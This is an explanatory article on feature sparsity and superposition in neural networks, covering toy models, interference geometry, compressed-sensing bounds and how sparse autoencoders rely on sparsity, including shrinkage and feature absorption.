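# Feature Sparsity and Superposition in Neural Networks

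## What does it mean for a feature to be sparse?

In research on how neural networks work internally, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a piece of text being in Arabic script or part of an image containing a curve. A feature is sparse when it is active on few inputs. Interest in feature sparsity comes mostly from its link to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Features that are seldom active together can share dimensions with little interference. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in trained networks, also depend on only a few features being active at a time.

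### Features, directions and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector, whose length is the layer's number of dimensions. Researchers call the entries neurons where the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. One common function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

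A feature can be spread over many neurons rather than having one of its own. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked for a neuron for Arabic script in a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They checked the twenty inputs that activated each neuron most, and only one neuron had any Arabic among them, in a single example. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active units, to find a vector in the 512-dimensional space whose strength in the activations tracked Arabic script. The vector was spread over many neurons, 27 of which had coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. Subtracting this component from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which is good evidence that the model used it.

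A vector of this kind is a feature direction. The standard picture treats an activation vector h as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its value, which is zero when the feature is absent. In an English sentence, a feature for Arabic script has a value of zero, so its term adds nothing to the sum.

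A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. One neuron in the same small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, and the features cannot each have their own neuron. The overlap between directions causes interference, which is the error that other active features add when one feature is read. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1 and the second feature has the value 5, reading the first feature by taking the dot product of h with its direction gives a value that is 0.5 too high.

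Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features, each represented by its own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still don't interfere because their directions remain at right angles.

Any statement about how often features occur depends on what counts as a feature, which is unsettled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people can understand, but a network may well use properties that nobody has understood yet. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote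 a neuron, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

### Feature sparsity and activation probability

The usual definition comes from the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues. Each artificial feature has a sparsity Sᵢ, which is the probability that its value is exactly zero on a random input. Otherwise, its value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In most of the experiments, all features have the same sparsity, S. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) follows the same convention. Others, including Shi and colleagues, use the activation probability p = 1 − S, which is the probability that the feature is nonzero.

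"High sparsity" means that a feature is rarely active, so a feature with S = 0.999 is active on one input in a thousand. Most of the interesting cases have S close to 1, where a small change in S can make a large relative difference to how often a feature is active. Going from S = 0.99 to S = 0.999, for example, makes the feature ten times rarer. For this reason, the activation probability p = 1 − S is often easier to think with.

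Both numbers depend on the data as well as the feature. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data, so a feature active on exactly those tokens would have p = 0.0013 there. On a collection of Arabic newspapers, the same feature would have p close to 1.

A feature's sparsity also depends on the unit of counting. Suppose 0.13% of tokens are Arabic and every document has 1,000 tokens. If the Arabic tokens were scattered at random, about 73% of documents would contain at least one. If they all sat in documents written wholly in Arabic, only 0.13% of documents would. Real text is presumably closer to the second case, but converting one figure to the other requires knowing how the tokens cluster. Similarly, few positions in a photograph contain a horizontal edge, but nearly every photograph contains one somewhere.

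A feature's measured sparsity also depends on the threshold for counting it as "active". In the toy data an absent feature is exactly zero, so no threshold is needed. In a trained network researchers have only estimates of the feature values, and many of the estimates are small and ambiguous. For example, when the Arabic-script unit in the autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic. Above an activation of 5, 98% were. Counting every nonzero value therefore includes many tokens that are not Arabic, while a high cut-off excludes Arabic tokens on which the unit is only weakly active. The unit also missed some Arabic tokens altogether, including several instances of the prefix "al-", which activated a different unit. The activation frequency of such a unit is therefore not quite the frequency of the property it is named after.

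### Other things called sparse

Feature sparsity describes one feature across many inputs. A different quantity is the number of features that are active on one input, the active count or L0. (The name comes from the "L0 norm" of a vector, the count of its nonzero entries.) People call a representation sparse when this count is small, and the two usages are easy to run together because a simple equation connects them. The expected active count is the sum of the activation probabilities:

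E[L0] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Even when every feature is very sparse, a fair number can be active on the same token. If each of 100,000 features is active on one token in a thousand, an average of 100 features are active per token. With a million features active at the same rate, the average is 1,000.

Features can differ widely in how often they are active and still produce the same average number of active features (L0), so a measured L0 gives very little information about how rare the rarest features are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built two artificial datasets with 3,200 features each and an average of 20 active features. In one, every feature was active with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in a hundred.

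The sum also doesn't determine how the active count varies between inputs. The equation holds whether or not the features are independent, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. If the 100,000 features in the example are independent, nearly every token has between 70 and 130 active. If they all switch on together, one token in a thousand has all 100,000 active and the rest have none. The average is 100 in both cases. Real data presumably lie somewhere between, since related properties occur together. The artificial benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) was designed to imitate real features and includes correlations of this sort. It has 16,384 features and an average L0 of 34, so the average feature is active on about 0.2% of samples.

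Neuroscientists make this distinction with the terms lifetime sparseness and population sparseness. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* defines a neuron as having high lifetime sparseness if it responds to few stimuli, and a group of neurons as having high population sparseness if few of them are active at any given time. Feature sparsity is a lifetime measure, and L0 is a population measure. A common formula for the lifetime sparseness of a unit with response r is 1 − (E[r])²/E[r²], with the averages taken over stimuli. If the response is always 0 or 1, E[r] and E[r²] both equal p, so the formula reduces to 1 − p, which is S. Averaging over units for a single stimulus gives the population version, which reduces to the fraction of units that are inactive. The two measures therefore have the same average for on-off responses. They can differ for graded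 responses, and *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images* cautions that the two notions are not always related in an obvious way.

"Sparse" can also describe neurons that rarely fire. The same statistic may be applied to neurons instead of features. For example, *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* defines the "non-firing sparseness" of a unit in an image network as the fraction of 2,000 images to which it did not respond. A polysemantic neuron that fires for any of twenty independent features, each with p = 0.001, fires on about 2% of inputs, twenty times as often as any one of those features occurs. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as exploiting this gap between the sparsity of neurons and that of the underlying features.

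Neurons can remain polysemantic even when they are made sparser. Bricken and colleagues found this in models where only one neuron could be active at a time. They explain it with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D. Each input contains exactly one feature, and each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

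Finally, a weight matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero, as they are after engineers prune a network by deleting its weakest connections. This kind of sparsity doesn't depend on the input. It also doesn't determine how often features are active. Whether a network has few connections or many, it may have features that are active all the time or almost never.

### Rarity and importance

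A rare feature need not be a minor one. In the toy experiments each feature has an importance Iᵢ, which Elhage and colleagues define as a multiplier on the squared error in the training loss:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The sum runs over features and inputs, and x′ᵢ is the model's reconstruction of xᵢ. Importance is how much an error on the feature matters, and the activation probability is how often the feature is present for the model to reconstruct.

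Their example of an important feature is a floppy-ear detector in a network that classifies ImageNet images. Floppy ears are much less common in images than plain edges, but ImageNet includes many dog breeds, and telling them apart is a large part of the task. Arabic script is a similar case in language. It is very rare in the data that Bricken and colleagues used, but a model that fails to detect it when it occurs is unlikely to predict the next character correctly.

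In the toy loss, a feature's importance I trades off against its probability p of being active. If a model ignores a feature by always outputting zero for it, the error is x² when the feature is active and zero otherwise. The average of x² is ⅓ when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the expected loss per input is I × p/3. Ignoring a feature with p = 0.001 and importance 100 therefore adds the same expected loss as ignoring one with p = 0.1 and importance 1. However, the two features differ in how often they are active alongside others, which is why rarity affects superposition in a way that importance does not.

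### Why researchers expected features to be sparse

The expectation that features are sparse came from research on vision and predates the study of superposition. Natural images are structured enough that each can be described with a few elements from a large stock, such as short edges at particular places and angles. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, built a theory of the visual cortex on this idea. They had already shown that a code trained to represent natural images with sparse activity develops elements resembling the receptive fields of simple cells, the neurons in the first visual area of the cortex that respond to edges and bars. The 1997 paper focuses especially on overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The elements of such a code overlap, and sparsity selects only those that a given image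 needs. A network with more features than dimensions is in a similar situation.

Both Elhage and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues refer readers to the section "Why Sparseness?" in Olshausen and Field's paper. Its support for them is somewhat indirect, because it concerns images and brains and applies to language models only by analogy. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) also observe that earlier work, including Olshausen and Field's, implicitly treated population and lifetime sparseness as interchangeable. The difference matters because an argument that few elements suffice for each image bears directly on L0, but it implies a low average p only when the total number of elements is large. Even then, some elements could be active most of the time.

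Elhage and colleagues illustrate sparsity in language with examples. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music. They add that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, and guess that these authors are mentioned in significantly fewer than one in a million tokens.

The examples are somewhat persuasive, but they are not a representative sample, because people trying to think of a feature are likely to think of something specific, and specific things are rare. "This text is in English" is an equally good candidate, and in most training data it would be active on the majority of tokens. The figure of one in a million is a guess about how often certain names occur in text, and a network could represent those people through a combination of more common features.

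Feature sparsity entered this research as an explicit motivating assumption. Elhage and colleagues list it among the assumptions they built into their artificial data, so their experiments can show what follows if features are sparse, but not that features in real networks are sparse. Bricken and colleagues call the sparsity of natural variables a "long-standing hypothesis" and say only that the known features of language models are "suggestive of highly sparse variables". Researchers could not measure how often features occur until they had methods for identifying features in trained networks, and the leading method assumes sparsity when searching for them.

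## Why can rarely active features share dimensions?

Two features that share a dimension interfere with each other, but a suitable decoder can remove the interference when only one is active. Errors then occur only on inputs where both are active. As independent features become rarer, these inputs become rarer much faster. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, both are active on one in ten thousand.

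### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, and each equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A layer with a single dimension stores them as

h = f₁ − f₂

The two feature directions are antipodal, meaning they point in opposite directions. A decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only f₁ is active, h is 1 and the decoder correctly returns 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂. If only f₂ is active, h is −1 and the decoder is also correct. If both are active, they cancel, so h is 0 and the decoder returns 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total squared error is 2p².

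Without sharing, the layer can use its dimension for f₁ and always output zero for f₂. The output is then wrong whenever f₂ is active, so the expected error is p. Sharing has a lower expected error when 2p² < p, which means p < 1/2.

That comparison slightly understates how well the layer that keeps one feature can perform, because zero is not the best estimate of the missing feature. Using the feature's mean, p, instead reduces the expected error to its variance, p(1 − p), and lowers the break-even point from 1/2 to 1/3.

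| p | Share the dimension: 2p² | Keep one, read the other as zero: p | Keep one, guess the other's mean: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

At p = 0.01 the choice of guess hardly matters, and sharing reduces the error by a factor of about 50.

The benefit of sharing a dimension depends on the ReLU. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. When only f₂ is active, this gives p − 1/2 instead of 0, so the linear decoder makes errors even when a single feature is active. Those inputs become rare only as fast as the features do, so the linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance (R² = 1/2) for every p. The ReLU decoder has R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01. The linear readout's error over both features totals p(1 − p), the same as keeping one feature and guessing the other's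 mean, so sharing gains nothing with a linear decoder, however rare the features are.

The same holds in larger layers. A bound in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that if n independent features have equal variance, any linear encoder and decoder with m dimensions between them lose at least (n − m)/n of the total variance. For 400 features in 30 dimensions, the minimum loss is 92.5%, whether the features are active half the time or once in a million inputs. As a result, a linear probe, which is a linear readout trained to detect a known property, can score badly on a feature that the layer does represent.

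### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied the general case with a small network that compresses n feature values into m dimensions, as h = Wx, and then tries to recover them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, and the bias b has one entry per feature. Training minimises L, the importance-weighted squared error introduced earlier.

If all features have the same sparsity S, the expected loss splits into terms according to how many features are active:

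L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ

Here Lₖ collects the loss on inputs with exactly k active features. Each additional active feature multiplies the coefficient by (1 − S)/S, which goes to zero as S approaches 1. For a fixed number of features, L₀ and L₁ therefore dominate at high sparsity. L₀ only penalises positive biases, so the interesting term is L₁. When the active feature has the value 1, it becomes

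L₁ = Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum runs over features and shrinks as the model represents more of them. The second runs over pairs of different features and measures interference when feature i is active and feature j is not, so the output for j should be zero. If the dot product wⱼ·wᵢ is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU sets that output to zero, so negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active.

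A negative bias can also remove false readings caused by small positive overlaps. For example, a bias of −0.1 cancels the false reading from a dot product of 0.1. The bias also lowers the readings of active features, and the model can only partly compensate by lengthening a feature's direction. A squared length of 1.1 restores a value of 1, but a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.45.

Without the ReLU, the loss has a similar form:

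L ∼ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

Squaring penalizes a negative overlap as much as a positive one. Elhage and colleagues point out that representing more features than dimensions is then never worthwhile. With m dimensions, the linear model keeps the m most important features at every level of sparsity.

L₁ may not dominate when n is large, even if features are sparse. With 400 features and S = 0.99, four features are active on average, and about 91% of inputs have at least two active features. However, two features interfere only if their directions are not orthogonal. In an antipodal pair, each feature interferes only with its partner, and the chance that both are active is one in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained models often arrange features in small, mutually orthogonal groups, which keeps interference rare.

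Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, form another such group. The dot product of any two is −1/2, so the ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly. If all three features are active with the same value, though, their contributions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an empty one.

### What the trained models learned

The formulas show which arrangements would have a low loss, but not whether training finds them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed in experiments that it often does. The current view that sparsity drives superposition comes from those experiments.

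In the simplest experiment, a model has two dimensions to represent five features of different importance. When every feature is always active (0% sparsity), the model gives the two most important features a dimension each and doesn't represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important as two antipodal pairs, but not the fifth. At 90%, it represents all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have positive dot products, so this arrangement introduces interference that the ReLU alone can't remove.

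Later work finds the same pattern in models of other sizes. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), models with 100 features and 20 dimensions drop most features at S = 0.7 or below and represent all of them at S = 0.98 or above. A feature counts as represented if its direction has a length of at least 0.01, which is a lenient threshold.

A second experiment varied importance as well as sparsity. The model had one dimension for two features, the first with importance 1 and the second with an importance I between 0.1 and 10. Depending on I and S, it represented only the first feature, only the second, or both as an antipodal pair. The on/off example suggests why importance matters. Sharing the dimension gives a loss of (1 + I)p², while dropping the less important feature gives a loss of p or Ip, whichever is smaller. If one feature is ten times as important as the other,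 sharing is better only when p is below 1/11, compared with 1/2 for equal importance.

Elhage and colleagues described the boundaries between these outcomes as a phase change, because the best arrangement jumps from one to another. Their theoretical version compared only three candidate solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found another regime, at low sparsity and with both features important, where the two weights are nearly equal, at about 1/√2. The model then outputs roughly the average of the two features for both. If both are always active, this gives an expected error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for keeping one feature and outputting zero for the other. A bias would remove this advantage, because the model could then keep one feature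 and output the other's mean, which also gives 1/12.

The third experiment used 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured the dimensions per represented feature as m/‖W‖², where m is the number of dimensions and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions. As sparsity increased, this ratio fell unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. On the second plateau, the model represents about 60 features, in antipodal pairs. Geometry probably explains much of this, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps altogether, and antipodal pairs reach that limit.

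The share of a dimension that an individual feature receives is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. Each member of an antipodal pair has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values in the trained models clustered at this and other fractions, such as 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such neat geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

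### When one feature is rarer than the rest

Making all features rarer favours sharing dimensions, but making one feature rarer than the others can cause the model to drop it. Elhage and colleagues showed this with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs. The best solution arranges the features as a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other features' directions moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the model arranged the other four as two antipodal pairs and no longer represented the rare feature.

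A rarer feature is less useful to represent, but its collisions also cause less error. In the on/off example with separate probabilities p₁ and p₂, sharing gives an expected loss of 2p₁p₂, while dropping f₂ gives p₂. Making f₂ rarer reduces both losses in proportion, so sharing is better whenever p₁ < 1/2, however rare f₂ is.

In a pentagon, positive overlaps add error that does not shrink in this way. A rare feature's neighbours cause false readings of it whenever they are active. As the feature becomes rarer, the benefit of representing it falls while these false readings continue. This is probably part of why the model eventually drops it.

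High sparsity doesn't guarantee that a model represents a feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance but separate activation probabilities, describes a partial phase in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. A model can also drop features because they have low importance. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a model with 32 features, 8 dimensions and sparsity S = 0.95 represented 22 features and dropped the 10 least important.

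### A threshold that depends on kurtosis

A different toy model gives an exact condition for sharing. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, trained a layer with too few neurons to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ acts as the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

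L = (k − 1) Σ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum again covers pairs of different features. The number k is the kurtosis, E[x⁴]/E[x²]², which is large when most of a feature's variance comes from occasional extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A large k gives more weight to representing each feature accurately and relatively less to avoiding overlap.

The threshold is exactly 3. At or below it, the most important features receive one dimension each and the rest receive none. Above it, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and the most important of these can be up to (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least.

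If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and equally likely to be +1 or −1 when nonzero, then E[x²] and E[x⁴] both equal p. Its kurtosis is therefore p/p² = 1/p, and sharing becomes possible when p < 1/3. At p = 0.1, the kurtosis is 10 and the band covers a 4.5-fold range of importance. At p = 0.01, the band covers nearly a 50-fold range.

The 1/3 threshold matches the break-even point of the on/off example, but it changes with the distribution of the nonzero values. If they are uniformly distributed around zero, the kurtosis is 9/(5p) and the threshold becomes p < 0.6. A feature can also qualify without being sparse. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, has a kurtosis of 6, although its values are almost never exactly zero.

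Scherlis and colleagues also found that the activation function and the task affect whether a model ignores a feature, represents it in shared dimensions or gives it a dimension of its own. A toy model's exact thresholds are therefore unlikely to apply to a language model.

### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent, so how often they are both active depends only on how often each is active. Suppose now that f₁ and f₂ are each active with probability p and both active with probability q. Storing them as an antipodal pair gives an average error of 2q, and dropping one gives an average error of p. Sharing is therefore better when q < p/2, meaning that the second feature is active on less than half of the inputs where the first is active. Two features that are each active on 40% of inputs but never together can share a dimension without error. Two features that always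 occur together make a bad antipodal pair even if they are very rare.

The models that Elhage and colleagues trained largely follow this logic. They place features that never co-occur in opposite directions. They place features that always co-occur at right angles if there is room, and side by side if there isn't. With even less room, the model merges a correlated pair into one direction that stores their sum. With three such pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when p was below about 0.05, and all three had merged by about p = 0.25.

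Overlap between correlated features can even be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU network on data recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text. In one model, the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped positively, so the presence of "December" helped the model reconstruct "Christmas". The model depended almost entirely on such help from other words to reconstruct "Beatles". It did so very poorly when "Beatles" was the only active word, but with an R² above 0.5 in real passages. The ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false activations of "Beatles" in similar passages without the word.

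These results also limit the earlier conclusion about linear decoders, which assumed independent features. When features are correlated, much of their variance lies in fewer dimensions, and a linear decoder can recover it. Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder reconstructed the twelve month names with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles. In another of their models, which had 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words met a looser threshold for linear decoding (R² of 0.5), while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

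Useful overlap was most common when dimensions were very scarce or when training penalised large weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of roughly unit length for every feature, whereas the linear solution needs a total squared length of only m. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each mechanism dominates, and data on the presence or absence of words is much simpler than a language model's activations.

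### Polysemantic neurons with dimensions to spare

Sparsity explains why sharing can be worthwhile when dimensions are scarce, but a neuron can also respond to several features in a network with at least as many dimensions as features. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random initial weights can tie several features to the same neuron by chance, and that regularisation or noise during training can preserve this arrangement. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

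Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) add in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that noise such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, can make a network more likely to store a feature redundantly across several neurons. A polysemantic neuron in a trained network may therefore result from a shortage of dimensions, an accident of initialisation or noise, and knowing how sparse its features are is not enough to tell which.

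## How do sparse autoencoders rely on feature sparsity?

The toy models show how a network could store many features in few dimensions. To read those features back, researchers must work out the values of several thousand features from perhaps 512 numbers that a layer supplies for each token. A system with more unknowns than equations normally has infinitely many solutions. Sparse autoencoders depend on nearly all the values being zero, because the system may then have only one solution with few nonzero entries, and a search for that solution can succeed.

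### Recovering many values from few numbers

Compressed sensing studies when sparse features can be recovered from a smaller number of measurements, such as a network's activations. Suppose there are n features with known directions, and at most k are active on any input. By a classical result, a width of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover the feature values exactly for every such input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) starts from this result. Basis pursuit is one method that achieves this recovery. Among all the feature vectors that would produce the observed activations, it selects the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

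In the toy data each feature is active with probability p, so k is about np and the width is of order −np log p. The table lists values of this expression for 10,000 features, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

| p | Average active count | −np log p | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 2,303 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 461 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 69 | 145 |

Only the comparison between rows means much, because the constants are missing. Making the features a hundred times rarer reduces the width by a factor of about 33. The width still grows in proportion to n when p is fixed. The common claim that a layer can hold exponentially many features assumes a fixed k, so each feature must become rarer as the number of features grows.

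Basis pursuit runs a new search for every input, whereas a linear probe reads a feature with one fixed vector. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions linear probes need to recover every feature value to within ε, for every combination of up to k active features. They proved that order k² log n is enough and that order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The k² factor comes from interference between features. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. In the worst case, the overlaps with k active features all have the same sign and add up, so each must stay below about ε/k, which requires m to be at least of order k²/ε². Using different vectors to store and read a feature does not avoid the problem.

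For on/off features, adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't avoid the k² bound either. This is consistent with the toy models, where the ReLU made sharing worthwhile by removing interference on typical inputs. The k² bound concerns the worst inputs, on which interference can be as large as the signal.

Typical inputs need far fewer dimensions than a guarantee covering every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers random feature directions and one fixed set of k active features out of n. The overlaps between directions then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k, and on the order of k log n dimensions are enough with high probability. For 10,000 features, 10 of them active, and a tolerated error of 0.5, Vompa's formula gives 1,161 dimensions for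 a 99% chance of success without noise. The construction of Garg and colleagues, which covers every combination, gives about 18,400 at the same confidence, more than one dimension per feature. Occasional errors are presumably acceptable in a language model, so the smaller figure seems more relevant, although the model's feature directions are not random.

### When the directions are unknown

These results all assume that the feature directions are known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. Researchers have only activation vectors, and must find both the directions and the feature values from them, a problem called dictionary learning or sparse coding.

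Sparsity also makes feature directions easier to identify. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features. If both features are active on nearly every input, the activation vectors form a cloud, and many pairs of axes describe it equally well. If the features are seldom active together, most of the nonzero vectors lie on two rays from the origin, which point in the feature directions.

Dictionary learning assumes that each activation vector needs only a few dictionary entries. Some such assumption is necessary because accurate reconstruction is not enough to find the features. For example, a dictionary with two entries per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, reconstructs every vector perfectly but reveals nothing new. Shi and colleagues make the general point that reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between different explanations of the same data.

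### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues used a simple form of dictionary learning. Given an activation vector h, the encoder computes the activations a of the latents, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

a = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d a + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are weight matrices, and bₑ and b_d are biases. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, so ĥ is a sum of directions weighted by activations, like the sum of feature directions that the standard picture assumes. Training minimises

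‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of activation and so pushes most latents to zero. It is used instead of the number of active latents because that number changes in jumps and has zero gradient everywhere else, so gradient descent can't minimize it. The columns of W_d have length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long, without making the latents sparser.

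Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron layer described earlier. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. Some latents stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

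They chose this method over more powerful algorithms partly because it scales to large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the network itself cannot access. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, so the network is certainly not performing it. A linear map followed by a ReLU is closer to what the network's own layers do. Vompa replies that transformers can implement iterative decoding, so they may store features too densely for a one-step encoder to recover. Vompa's alternative encoder repeatedly corrects its estimate using the part of the activation vector not yet accounted for.

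Later variants mostly change how the autoencoder limits the number of active latents. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero, which fixes how many are active and removes the need for a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and passes on only activations above it.

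### Why not make the network itself sparse?

Training a network whose own neurons rarely fire would be more direct, but such a network can still get a lower loss from neurons with several meanings, as in the earlier one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues.

That advantage depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models. Under squared error, the predictions in the example have an average loss of 1/2 whether the neuron responds to one feature or to two. Training an autoencoder on squared error therefore doesn't favor latents with several meanings in the same way. Bricken and colleagues give this as a reason to expect cleaner units from an autoencoder than from a sparse network.

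In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes that neurons need replacing as units of analysis, and attributes much of the apparent mixing in the early image network InceptionV1 to architectural problems and weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same size and training data. The essay presents its broader thesis as a working hypothesis.

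### Sparse features and sparse latents

Sparse autoencoders assume that a network's features are rarely active. Their training also forces most latents to be inactive on each input, whether or not that assumption is true. For example, a TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents and k = 32 has an average activation frequency of at most 32/4,096, or about 0.8%, on any data, so its sparse latents are not evidence that the network's features are sparse.

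Even when the premise is true, the solution with the lowest training loss may not match the features. This can happen in at least three ways.

**Shrinkage.** The L1 penalty makes activations too small. Suppose one feature is active with value v, and one latent points in exactly the right direction. The loss is (v − a)² + λa, which is smallest at

a = v − λ/2

The activation is lower than the true feature value by half the penalty weight λ, and any feature value below λ/2 becomes zero. With λ = 1, a value of 5 becomes 4.5 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.

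TopK avoids this bias because it does not penalize the size of an activation. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) describes another fix, the gated autoencoder, which separates detecting a feature from estimating its value. Both methods address shrinkage fairly directly, but they still limit how many latents are active, and that limit causes the other two problems.

**Absorption.** Suppose a network has one feature for dogs and another for golden retrievers, with perpendicular directions and a value of 1 when active. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an autoencoder with one latent per feature activates both latents for a golden retriever. It could instead activate a single latent that points halfway between the two directions and represents "dog and golden retriever". The dog latent would then be active only for other dogs. The reconstruction would still be perfect,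 the number of active latents would fall from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty would fall from 2 to √2, or about 1.4.

A one-step encoder can implement this exactly by subtracting the golden-retriever component from the dog component, which gives the dog latent a value of 1 for an ordinary dog and 0 for a golden retriever. The latent then looks like a dog detector on most examples but stays off for golden retrievers without an obvious reason. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this behaviour in *A is for Absorption* (2025). Making the features rarer doesn't remove the incentive, because golden retrievers are always dogs, however seldom either appears.

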